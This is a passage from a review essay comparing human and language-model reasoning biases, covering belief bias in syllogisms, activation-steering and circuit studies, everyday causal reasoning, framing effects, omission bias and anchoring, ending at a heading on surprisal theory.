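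This matters for Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable model whose direct answers the teams reported. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) asked it to judge the English arguments directly. It was right on about 98% of them, with a content effect of 2.13, about what an unbiased system would get. The researchers attribute two of its mistakes to plausible conclusions, but two are too few to establish a bias, and the mistakes changed when the researchers repeated the test. In 12 languages, accuracy was 97% and the content effect was 4.16.

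The same team got a perfect score in English by using Gemini only to reduce each argument to a bare form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A", and an ordinary program to look up whether that form was valid. Only 24 of the 256 possible forms are valid. Kartáč and colleagues split the task in a similar way with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. On 500 training examples, accuracy rose from 84% to 96% and the content effect fell from 14.67 to 2.28 when the model translated the arguments for a theorem prover instead of judging them itself. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports less success from training small models on logical notation, with a best combined score of 27.80.

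### Does reasoning remove the bias or only the mistakes?

Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) reported that people also showed less belief bias when they didn't have to answer quickly. Dual-process theory explains this with two kinds of thinking: a fast, intuitive kind that relies on belief and a slow, deliberate kind that can overrule it. A model whose bias decreases when it writes out its reasoning might seem to be doing the same thing.

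But a content effect has to shrink when a model gets better at the task. CE can never exceed twice the error rate, so at an accuracy of 96.7% it can be at most 0.066. A low CE may only mean that there are few errors left. It is more informative to ask where the remaining errors fall. If belief makes no difference, half of them should fall on arguments where belief and logic conflict, as long as all four types count equally. The accuracies from Bertolazzi and colleagues give these shares:

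| Model and way of answering | Accuracy | CE | Share of errors where belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 81.6% | 0.348 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 94.6% | 0.096 | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 86.5% | 0.213 | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 96.7% | 0.014 | 64% |

In Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning removed most of the mistakes, but nearly all the remaining ones were still in the direction of belief. Its content effect fell because the task had become easier, while belief influenced its mistakes as strongly as before. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained in long reasoning, the remaining errors were much less one-sided. This suggests that the bias really weakened, but the evidence is only about a dozen errors.

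More time does not always reduce the content effect in people either. On Lampinen and colleagues' Wason task, people who took longer were more accurate, but the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on realistic rules and stayed close to it on arbitrary ones. The content effect was larger in this group. Deliberation can therefore help people most where the content already helps them, whereas written reasoning helped the Qwen models most where the content misled them. However, the slowest people chose to take longer and may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the result does not show what extra time would do for everyone.

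Written reasoning may not reduce the bias in every model. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that the content effect in Llama 4 Maverick rose from 3.83 to 10.11 points when the worked examples in its instructions included step-by-step reasoning. But they tested only 200 syllogisms, and on a test of that size an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would show an effect of nearly 6 points by chance.

The decline in belief bias is therefore weak evidence that models reason as people do. Using a theorem prover also removes most of the bias, by a process clearly unlike human deliberation, and any method that judges validity well enough would do the same. Lampinen and colleagues add that a single network can give both belief-driven and logical answers, depending on the task and its instructions, so the change does not show that models have two kinds of thinking. A better test would use arguments hard enough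 that people and reasoning models make equally many mistakes, and then compare which arguments each group gets wrong.

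## What inside the model makes content sway its answers

A model that accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion is true may have no grasp of logical form, or it may work out the form before its knowledge of the world interferes. Both can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have looked inside open models for where logical form and belief interact.

### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

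Bertolazzi and colleagues found a content effect in all ten Qwen and Gemma models they tested and looked for its source in the models' activations. A layer's activations at one position in the text can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, their points should tend to lie in different parts of that space.

The researchers gave a model syllogisms and recorded its activations at the last token before it answered. They then averaged the activations for the arguments it called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

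validity vector = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

They sorted the arguments by the model's own verdicts, whether or not those were correct, because they wanted to know what the model took to be valid. For plausibility, they asked it whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true, and computed a second vector:

plausibility vector = mean(called true) − mean(called false)

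Each vector is a difference between two averages and might not influence the model's answers, so the researchers tested both by steering. They added the validity vector to the model's activations when it had called an argument invalid, and subtracted the vector when it had called the argument valid. This reversed nearly every verdict when done in late layers, but almost none in early layers. Steering with the plausibility vector changed judgements of truth in the same way and at similar layers.

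The validity and plausibility vectors also pointed in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between validity and plausibility was between 0.53 and 0.64. For comparison, the researchers computed vectors for whether a request was harmless and for whether one word named a broader category than another, a task that used the same words as the syllogisms. The similarity of these vectors to the validity vector ranged from −0.17 to 0.13.

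This overlap suggests how belief could influence logical judgements. With a cosine of 0.6, a push along the plausibility direction also moves the activations 0.6 times as far along the validity direction. When the researchers applied the plausibility vector to a model that was judging arguments, it reversed verdicts about validity, and the validity vector likewise reversed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, using one task's vector on the other task reversed more than three quarters of the answers when applied at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half at the most effective layers.

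Another possible explanation is that the shared direction partly represents agreement in general. "Valid" and "true" both mean roughly that something is correct, and steering worked only in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its answer. The low similarity for "harmless" is evidence against a direction for approval of any kind, but neither comparison task asks whether a claim is correct. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from problem to problem could test this explanation.

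The overlap is linked to behaviour, which is some evidence that it matters. Across 57 combinations of model and instructions, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (CE). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Answering directly instead of writing out the reasoning made a larger difference to the CE, 0.188.

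Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity of the vectors. This is another gap in the account, and Bertolazzi and colleagues don't explain it. After written reasoning, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups with fewer cases near the boundary. This may help explain the result, because the same effect of plausibility on the activations would then reverse fewer answers.

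### Steering the bias away

If the overlap causes the bias, separating the two judgements should reduce it. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activations over all validity problems, subtracted its average over all plausibility problems, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

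The model therefore made almost as many mistakes as before, but a smaller share of them were on arguments where belief and logic conflicted. That share was about 97% before the intervention, and the new figures imply that it fell to about 60%, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased model. This is good evidence that the vector acts on the bias itself, although the researchers chose the layer by its results, so the figures may overstate the effect.

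In Qwen3-14B, CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The paper gives the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model with written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their vector from the model's successes and failures. They took the average activations for arguments that the model judged correctly and subtracted the average for arguments where content had misled it. Adding a multiple of this vector should move the model towards sound judgement. They tested eight small models on syllogisms drawn from a set of about 16,000, and tried multipliers from −3 to 3. Five of the results, without worked examples in the instructions, were:

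| Model | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 → 77.8 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 0 |

The smallest final values may mean no bias, since Kartáč and colleagues showed that even an unbiased model has a small content effect by chance. In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the best results came from a negative multiplier, which is puzzling because subtracting the vector should have moved the model towards its biased mistakes. Valentino and colleagues report that the sign of the multiplier controls accuracy on valid and invalid arguments. At least part of the vector's effect, then, is to make the model more or less likely to answer "valid", and some of the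 improvement may come from correcting a tendency to give that answer too often or too rarely.

No multiplier improved Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. For such models, the researchers varied the direction of the push by argument. Their program finds the training examples whose activations are most similar to those for the new argument, checks whether most are valid, and steers accordingly. This raised accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points. The activations must contain information about validity that the models don't fully use in their answers. But the program is given the correct labels for its training examples, so it does part of the classification.

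### A circuit for one kind of syllogism

Steering shows that form and belief interact near the end of the computation, but not how a model works out the form. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced how GPT-2 Medium does this. It is a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logit of C, the correct continuation, with that of B.

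They found a circuit, a small group of attention heads that together do the task:

1. Some heads favour B, because the text has already said that all A are B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and this information collects at the position of C.
3. One head in layer 11 reads the information about B and lowers B's score.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

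To locate these steps, the researchers replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the chain from A to C. They then copied activations from the run on the intact text into the run on the broken one and checked which ones restored the preference for C. To test the full circuit, they ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero. Performance fell when they ablated the circuit's heads, but was fully preserved when they ablated all the others instead. The circuit also still worked after changes from letters to numbers and from "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

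The outcome changed when the researchers used real words. The circuit was still necessary, whether the premises were true ("All men are humans") or false ("All people are blond"). But its heads alone were nearly enough to restore performance only when the premises were true, so with false premises the model was also relying on something outside the circuit.

A second test suggests that world knowledge affects the answer. As long as all A are B, the choice between B and C should not depend on what A is. With letters, changing A made practically no difference on average. With words, it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.66 logits, although the change varied widely between problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that additional heads, which carry knowledge about the words, contaminate a mechanism that works by form. The test shows that the word used for A affects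 the model's preference, but it does not identify those heads.

The form-based mechanism is limited. On the 15 kinds of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84% and was lowest on kinds with negative statements. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four kinds on which accuracy reached 60%. All 15 kinds were valid, so the experiment could not show whether the circuit distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", a process that suppresses the repeated term might also produce C, although that conclusion doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues regard the circuit as a kind of error correction, unlike the systematic rules that human experts apply.

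Several later models have similar circuits, including Llama 3.2 1B, which completed 100% of the syllogisms correctly with letters, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones. Qwen 2.5 models suppress B at a different position in the text. But Pythia 410M's accuracy fell from 99% with letters to 40% with true premises and 51% with false ones, whereas a bias toward believable content would have made it more accurate with true premises than with false ones.

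These internal studies cover models of at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest models that Poddar and colleagues tested had almost no belief bias, so the same entanglement may be weaker in them or may no longer affect their answers.

### Everyday problems

People rarely meet formal syllogisms outside a classroom. Studdiford and Lupyan asked whether content also governs ordinary reasoning about causes, which supposedly relies on an abstract model of the world. Someone with such a model should know that a thing to the north stays to the north when they turn around, whether it is a city or a painting.

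The researchers wrote 433 problems in 11 categories. In January 2025, 142 people recruited online answered 55 each. In about half of the problems, participants predicted an outcome, as in the stove problem. In the others, they learned the outcome and filled in a missing part of the situation, such as where the soup was. The researchers gave the same problems to 46 models.

People chose the right option 71% of the time. The model that resembled them most, Gemma 4 12B, was right 61% of the time. Some of the categories were:

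| Kind of problem | People correct | Gemma 4 12B, logit of right answer minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes a thing's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves a thing's state alone | 79% | 2.7 |
| Front, back, left and right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| Front, back, left and right of a nearby thing | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions of a nearby thing | 58% | −7.3 |

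Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, the correlation between the two measures was 0.89. The match was looser on individual problems, since averaging over a category hides differences between them. Even so, in 15 of the 22 combinations, Gemma predicted a participant's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did. With only about 20 problems per combination, this comparison could have missed some real differences. The models still helped predict human accuracy after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and how low a probability GPT-2 assigned them.

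Carelessness does not explain most of the human errors. Later in the session, people in a second group (the paper gives its size as 70 in one place and 49 in another) retried the problems they had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and people often wrote justifications for the same wrong answer.

The clearest content effects came from the follow-up, in which the problems differed only in an irrelevant noun. Besides the drop from 79% for coffee to under 1% for stew, people were twice as likely to say that knocking over an empty teapot made the table wet as to say the same of an empty jar.

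### Sorting the attention heads

To find out why the models' answers resembled people's, Studdiford and Lupyan sorted attention heads by what they responded to. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South" in "The painting is North of Ali". Three other variants changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain", and kept the same right answer.

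The researchers patched each head's activations from the variants into Gemma's run on the original problem, one head at a time. They measured how much each patch changed the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits, then averaged the changes over problems. This gave each head one score for changes of relation and another for changes of content. They ranked the heads by the difference between the two scores, with content-sensitive heads at one end and abstraction-sensitive heads at the other. A head that responded equally strongly to both kinds of change would fall in the middle, so this ranking largely misses heads that combine a relation with the things it relates. For 14 other models, the researchers used a faster approximation.

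The activations of content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than those of abstraction-sensitive heads did. The researchers then removed more and more heads by setting their outputs to zero, up to half of all the heads in the model. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly reduced Gemma's correlation with people. They estimated that the correlation was about 0.20 lower than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads, and about 0.21 lower than after removing random ones. Across all 15 models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12. Gemma had heads that encoded abstract relations, but removing them affected its correlation with people about as much as removing random heads did.

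Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns. On their account, the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, triggers an answer.

### Does ablation isolate the cause?

Removing important heads may damage a model, and a damaged model would resemble people less regardless of what those heads did. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random or abstraction-sensitive heads did. Accuracy here was measured by how strongly the models favoured right answers. General damage could therefore explain part of the lost resemblance.

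In the published estimates for Gemma 4 12B, by contrast, removing random heads reduced accuracy more than removing content-sensitive heads did, but it reduced the match with people less. This difference is the study's best evidence that content-sensitive heads have a specific role, and it comes from the one model chosen for being most like people.

Another problem is that content-sensitive heads tend to lie in earlier layers, so later heads depend on their output. Without them, a head that handles "north of" may receive little usable information about what is north of what, and fail too. The random heads came from anywhere in the network. A fairer control would remove random heads from the same layers. It would also replace each removed head's output with its average, as Kim and colleagues did, rather than with zero, which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

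Even a perfect ablation would not explain why the models' answers varied with content in the same way as people's. The coffee and stew versions of the follow-up problems differ only in content, so if one removes the heads that make a model's answers vary with content, those answers can no longer follow human differences between the two versions. This would be true of any process that uses information about stew, including an abstract model of the world.

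### Is human reasoning pattern matching too?

Studdiford and Lupyan extend their conclusion to people without having switched off any part of a human brain. They rely on the similarity between the models' answers and people's, which is evidence of pattern matching only if rival processes would produce different answers.

A rival explanation predicts much the same answers to the stew problem. Someone who fills in the missing facts sensibly and then reasons with a sound model of heat could still answer differently for coffee and stew. The text does not say that the stew is hot, and a person who turns on a stove with a stew nearby probably intends to heat it. Coffee on a table is usually hot already, and fewer people would warm it on a stove. When told that the soup got colder, people usually worked out that it had been on the table, so they evidently knew how stoves work. Studdiford and Lupyan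 acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which of two answers was more likely.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one problem, Ali stands close to a bowling ball and throws it, and the official answer for where the ball ends up is "close to," presumably because bowling balls are heavy. Only about 10% of people chose that answer. To be marked right, a person has to attend to the content instead of applying the general rule that thrown things move away.

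Errors on the compass problems are harder to explain as sensible guesswork. If a painting is north of Ali, it remains north of him when he turns around, whatever people assume about paintings. People still got many of these problems wrong, which suggests that they confused "north of" with "in front of". But changing the content made much less difference here: the gap between distant places and nearby things was only six percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The problems that best rule out sensible guesswork therefore show only a small effect of content in people, while the large difference between coffee and stew could be due to such guesswork.

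A better test would state the missing facts, such as that the stew is hot and that Ali is boiling an egg. People who had been filling in the gaps should then answer correctly for stew as well as for coffee. If they had instead been matching patterns, some of the difference should remain.

Studdiford and Lupyan claim that people usually rely on something other than abstract models, because most everyday situations are too open-ended for an abstract rule to help much. The results are compatible with this claim but do not require it. Studdiford and Lupyan do not deny that people have abstract models, and they point out that someone who makes the compass mistake can step back and recognise it.

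The most accurate models matched people's answers less closely. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average. Some decline in the match is inevitable, because a model that makes few errors can share only a few with people. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models may still match patterns but have learnt to form abstractions that suit the task. They could not inspect GPT-5.2's internals, and they did not analyse DeepSeek-R1's attention heads. DeepSeek-R1 still reasoned at greater length on problems that people found harder, so a model may stop making human errors even though the same problems remain harder for it.

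## Framing and other biases of judgement

Many decisions, such as whether to take a gamble, are partly a matter of taste, so a researcher can't identify an error from a single answer as they can with a syllogism. People can still be inconsistent, switching their choice when the same options are worded differently. This is called a framing effect, and researchers need at least two versions of a question to detect it.

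### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described by how many people would be saved, and another chose between the same programmes described by how many would die.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
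|---|---|---|
| Gains (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Losses (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 400 of the 600 die, 200 survive, so the two sure options have the same outcome. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, because ⅓ × 600 = 200. Yet the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when the options were described in terms of deaths.

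Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If the reference point is that everyone dies, 200 survivors are a gain. If it is that nobody dies, 400 deaths are a loss. For a gamble with one outcome *x* other than zero, the theory gives:

value = π(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is how much the outcome matters to the person, and π(p) is the weight the person gives its probability. The function v flattens out in both directions, so the first hundred lives matter more than the sixth hundred. Suppose, for example, that v is the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for losses, and that π(p) is simply p. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while the gamble is worth ⅓ × 24.5 = 8.2, so the person prefers the sure option. In the loss version, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while the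 gamble is worth ⅔ × −24.5 = −16.3, so the person prefers the gamble. In the theory, people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences. The theory's best-known claim, that losses hurt more than equal gains please, does not change either choice, because it multiplies the values of both options in the loss version by the same factor.

A rival explanation is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The sure option would then be better in the first wording than in the second. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reports that the psychologist David Mandel found that the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers.

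### From a famous problem to new ones

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave classic problems from psychology to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found a framing effect. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it was hard to interpret even then because the disease problem is a textbook example. Like the classic syllogisms, it may have been in the training data along with the usual answers. Programs can now produce new items in bulk. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models.

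Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios with the structure of the disease problem. They involve an outbreak threatening 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 pieces of municipal equipment and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option keeps a third for certain, and the gamble keeps everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in three in the outbreak and storm scenarios, and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

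The original wordings presented outcomes as gains in the outbreak and fund problems and as losses in the storm and wildfire problems. The researchers therefore added a mirrored version of each, so that every topic appeared in both wordings. They also added two paraphrases of each original. Six models made 11,519 choices in all, without writing out their reasoning. Before some choices, a model could ask to read some of seven cards about matters such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards.

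| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss wording | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with up to 2 cards | Gap with up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

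These figures come from the original and mirrored wordings, and the researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. Without cards, every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, as people do. The effect also appeared outside the outbreak scenario, so memorization of the answer to one textbook question can't fully explain it.

Using the textbook outbreak question may still affect the results. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, they chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario but one. The exception was the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", where GPT-4.1 chose it in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59. With cards and no outbreak topic, their gaps were three points or less. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths, but did not test which. A scenario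 about deaths with a different number of people and no disease would help distinguish these explanations.

Wording also mattered. The gap without cards differed by 7 to 50 points between the original scenarios and their paraphrases, depending on the model. A study that used only one wording could therefore report a large or a modest effect for the same model.

### Direction, size and limits

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, but direction alone is weak evidence of a human-like process. A shift can go only two ways, so a process that responded to the wording for some unrelated reason would have an even chance of matching people. The six matching results are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the models learnt from much of the same text.

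The size of the framing effect is more informative, although human studies do not give a single figure for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman's earlier report, *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980), found that 76% of people chose the sure option under one framing and 13% under the other, a gap of 63 points instead of 50. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 1998 meta-analysis in which the size of the effect depended on task design. *CogBias* (2026) describes earlier work that found effects in language models comparable to people's, and sometimes amplified in instruction-tuned models, though where in training such biases arise is a separate question.

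Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 79 points is larger than either of these human gaps. A model that reproduced human answers in their usual proportions should choose the sure option about 72% of the time under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose it every time under gain wording. An effect much larger than the human one is therefore evidence that the model differs from people, even when the effect is in the same direction. But part of the difference may come from what the percentages measure. The human figures describe 307 people with different tastes, while a model's figures describe one system answering repeatedly. If half of all people always switched with the wording and the rest never did, the group would show a gap of 50 points, although each person's gap would be either 100 or 0.

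Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points. But the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, worded as losses. Because topic, fatigue and wording changed together, we cannot tell from this comparison how large the framing effect was in these students, or whether the models' effect was larger.

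A human-like effect should also weaken or disappear under the same conditions as the human one. Tversky and Kahneman provide a striking example of such a limit. They asked people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

People were asked to make two decisions, one between a sure gain and a gamble, and the other between a sure loss and a gamble. 73% chose the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When another group of 86 people was shown the combined amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better one. A model that chooses the same way should make the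 mistake when the decisions are presented separately, but not when it is shown the combined amounts.

The cards were meant to test whether more information reduces the framing effect. In every model, the gap was smaller with up to two cards than with none, but there are several possible reasons. The task format also changed, because a model with cards had to choose them first, while a model without cards answered in one step. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, which could push a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost.

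One-sided cards cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's choices. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option 60% of the time with up to two cards and only 34% with up to four, although most of what it could read favoured the safe option. Students showed no clear gap in decisions made after opening two or more cards. They may differ from GPT-4o-mini in this respect, but they decided for themselves how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of the gain scenarios and 34% of the loss scenarios, which came later, so the groups may have differed in tiredness or interest.

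### Words or the value of outcomes?

Even if a model showed a framing effect as large as the one in people, the cause would still be unclear. The model might value gains and losses along a curve, as prospect theory says people do, or certain words in the prompt might simply make certain answers more probable.

Payne tried to separate these by removing the natural language. He first gave five models seven worded scenarios about business, careers, sport and international disputes. Each offered three choices worth half a point on average: a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. He scored these choices 0, 1 and 2 for risk, and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. In a scenario about a championship game, the difference was between +1.40 and +1.84 for every model, out of a maximum of +2. In one about a career decision,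 it was between −0.37 and −0.60 for every model, the reverse of the usual human effect.

Payne then gave two of the models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, a version in mathematical notation. They rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 runs. When they had to choose, they took the sure option in every valid run, whether or not the problem started from a loss. He concludes that the bias comes from the language.

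The experiment doesn't establish this, because the notation removed more than the words. The prompt defined the value function as V(Δ) = Δ, so every unit counted equally. Under prospect theory, framing effects arise partly because people don't value outcomes this way, so the instructions ruled out one of the causes the experiment was meant to test. Δ also measured the change from the current position, and every possible change was zero or positive. The supposed loss version therefore contained only gains, and prospect theory would predict that people choose the sure option there too. A better test would leave the value function unstated and include real losses.

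Another problem is that some of the worded versions describe different situations for gains and losses. In the gain version of the championship, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is 15 points behind has good reason to take risks, and someone whose industry is laying people off has good reason to take a guaranteed job. The models may have been responding sensibly to these facts.

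*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) has a related problem. The study gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, once with winnings and once with losses. It reports that conversational models were much more sensitive to this change than people were, while reasoning models were hardly sensitive. But winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcome in two ways. The study's measure also treats a complete reversal of choice as perfect consistency. Someone who takes a sure gain but gambles on a loss, as prospect theory predicts, gets the top score, and so does someone who chooses at random. A model that always takes the sure option gets the lowest score. The comparison therefore does not show that people are less prone to framing effects than conversational models.

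Reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, a result that is easier to interpret. In one pair, the choice was between a sure 3,500 and an 80% chance of 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average, so calculating the averages is enough to choose between them. In the disease problem, the options have the same average outcome, so the wording could still affect the choice. This may be why Payne found no consistent difference between the models that reasoned at length and the others. In one military scenario, o3 calculated that all three options had the same average and then chose different options in different runs.

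*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' advice on high-stakes decisions changes when the same probability is stated as a gain or as a loss, much as a doctor might mention a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Across seven models, the category of the recommendation changed in 32.4% of the matched groups of prompts, mostly by moving into or out of an uncertain answer rather than reversing. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form greatly reduced the effect. That result is useful to anyone who relies on such advice, but both explanations predict it, since in prospect theory the wording sets the reference point.

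*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest example of wording changing models' choices without a switch between gains and losses. Wang and Zhang told 82 models that every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One wording began with what would happen to the individual ("If you choose option A, you will survive"). The other described what would happen to everyone if a majority chose A and if a majority chose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

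Both wordings concern the same deaths, so a curve for gains and losses does not readily explain the change. The difference may lie in what each wording makes obvious, since the second only implies that A is safe. The shift was smaller when models wrote out their reasoning (B rose from 0.3% to 25.4%) than when they did not (5.4% to 81.1%), but the two groups of models were not matched. The wording could also affect a sensible guess about what other people will do, and the best choice depends on what they do. Wang and Zhang did not test people, so their experiment measures sensitivity to wording but does not show that this sensitivity is human-like.

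Prospect theory makes finer predictions that could reveal how a model values outcomes. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, only 42% preferred the 25% chance of $30 to the 20% chance of $45. But when they presented these reduced chances as a two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that offered the original options, 74% preferred the $30. If a model reproduced all three results with new amounts, that would be much better evidence of human-like valuation than if it merely chose a gamble more often when the options were described in terms of deaths.

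### Inaction, saying "no" and anchoring

Wording affects moral judgements too. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas. People often prefer a harm that follows from doing nothing to one that follows from acting, which psychologists call omission bias. In the first study, the models showed this bias more strongly than the 285 participants did. In a second study with 490 people, they found the omission bias again, and every model tested except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency that people lacked.

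A bias toward inaction is easy to confuse with a bias toward answering "no", just as belief bias is easy to confuse with a habit of answering "invalid". Suppose a model decides whether to report a colleague. Asked "Do you report her?", it favours reporting 10% of the time. Asked "Do you keep quiet?", it favours reporting 50% of the time, by answering "no". A researcher who used only the first question would see a very strong preference for inaction. The average, 30%, is a fairer figure to compare with people's, and the 40-point difference measures the bias toward "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases remained strong in the models when the dilemmas were more naturalistic, while people showed neither. The models therefore share people's bias toward inaction, but theirs differs in size and persists in dilemmas where people's disappears.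 They also have a bias toward "no" that people lack.

Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, needs a similar control. Wang and Zhang list it among the biases that earlier studies reported in models. But base models readily repeat recent text, so a number in the prompt could make the same digits more probable without affecting any judgement of quantity. A researcher could give the anchor in miles and ask for the estimate in kilometres. If the model is only repeating digits, its answers should cluster around the original number, whereas an anchored judgement of distance should move towards the converted figure.

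## Reading difficulty, word predictability and garden-path sentences

People also make mistakes when they read, but these rarely produce a wrong answer that a researcher could mark. Someone who reads "The girl fed the lamb" usually assumes that the girl gave the lamb some food. But if the sentence continues with "remained calm", it means that somebody fed lamb to the girl and she remained calm. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence, because it leads readers to a first interpretation that a later word rules out. The mistake shows up mostly as a delay at "remained" and the words after it. Researchers can time that delay and check whether a language model gives those words a low probability, and whether that probability is low enough to account for the delay.

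### Surprisal theory

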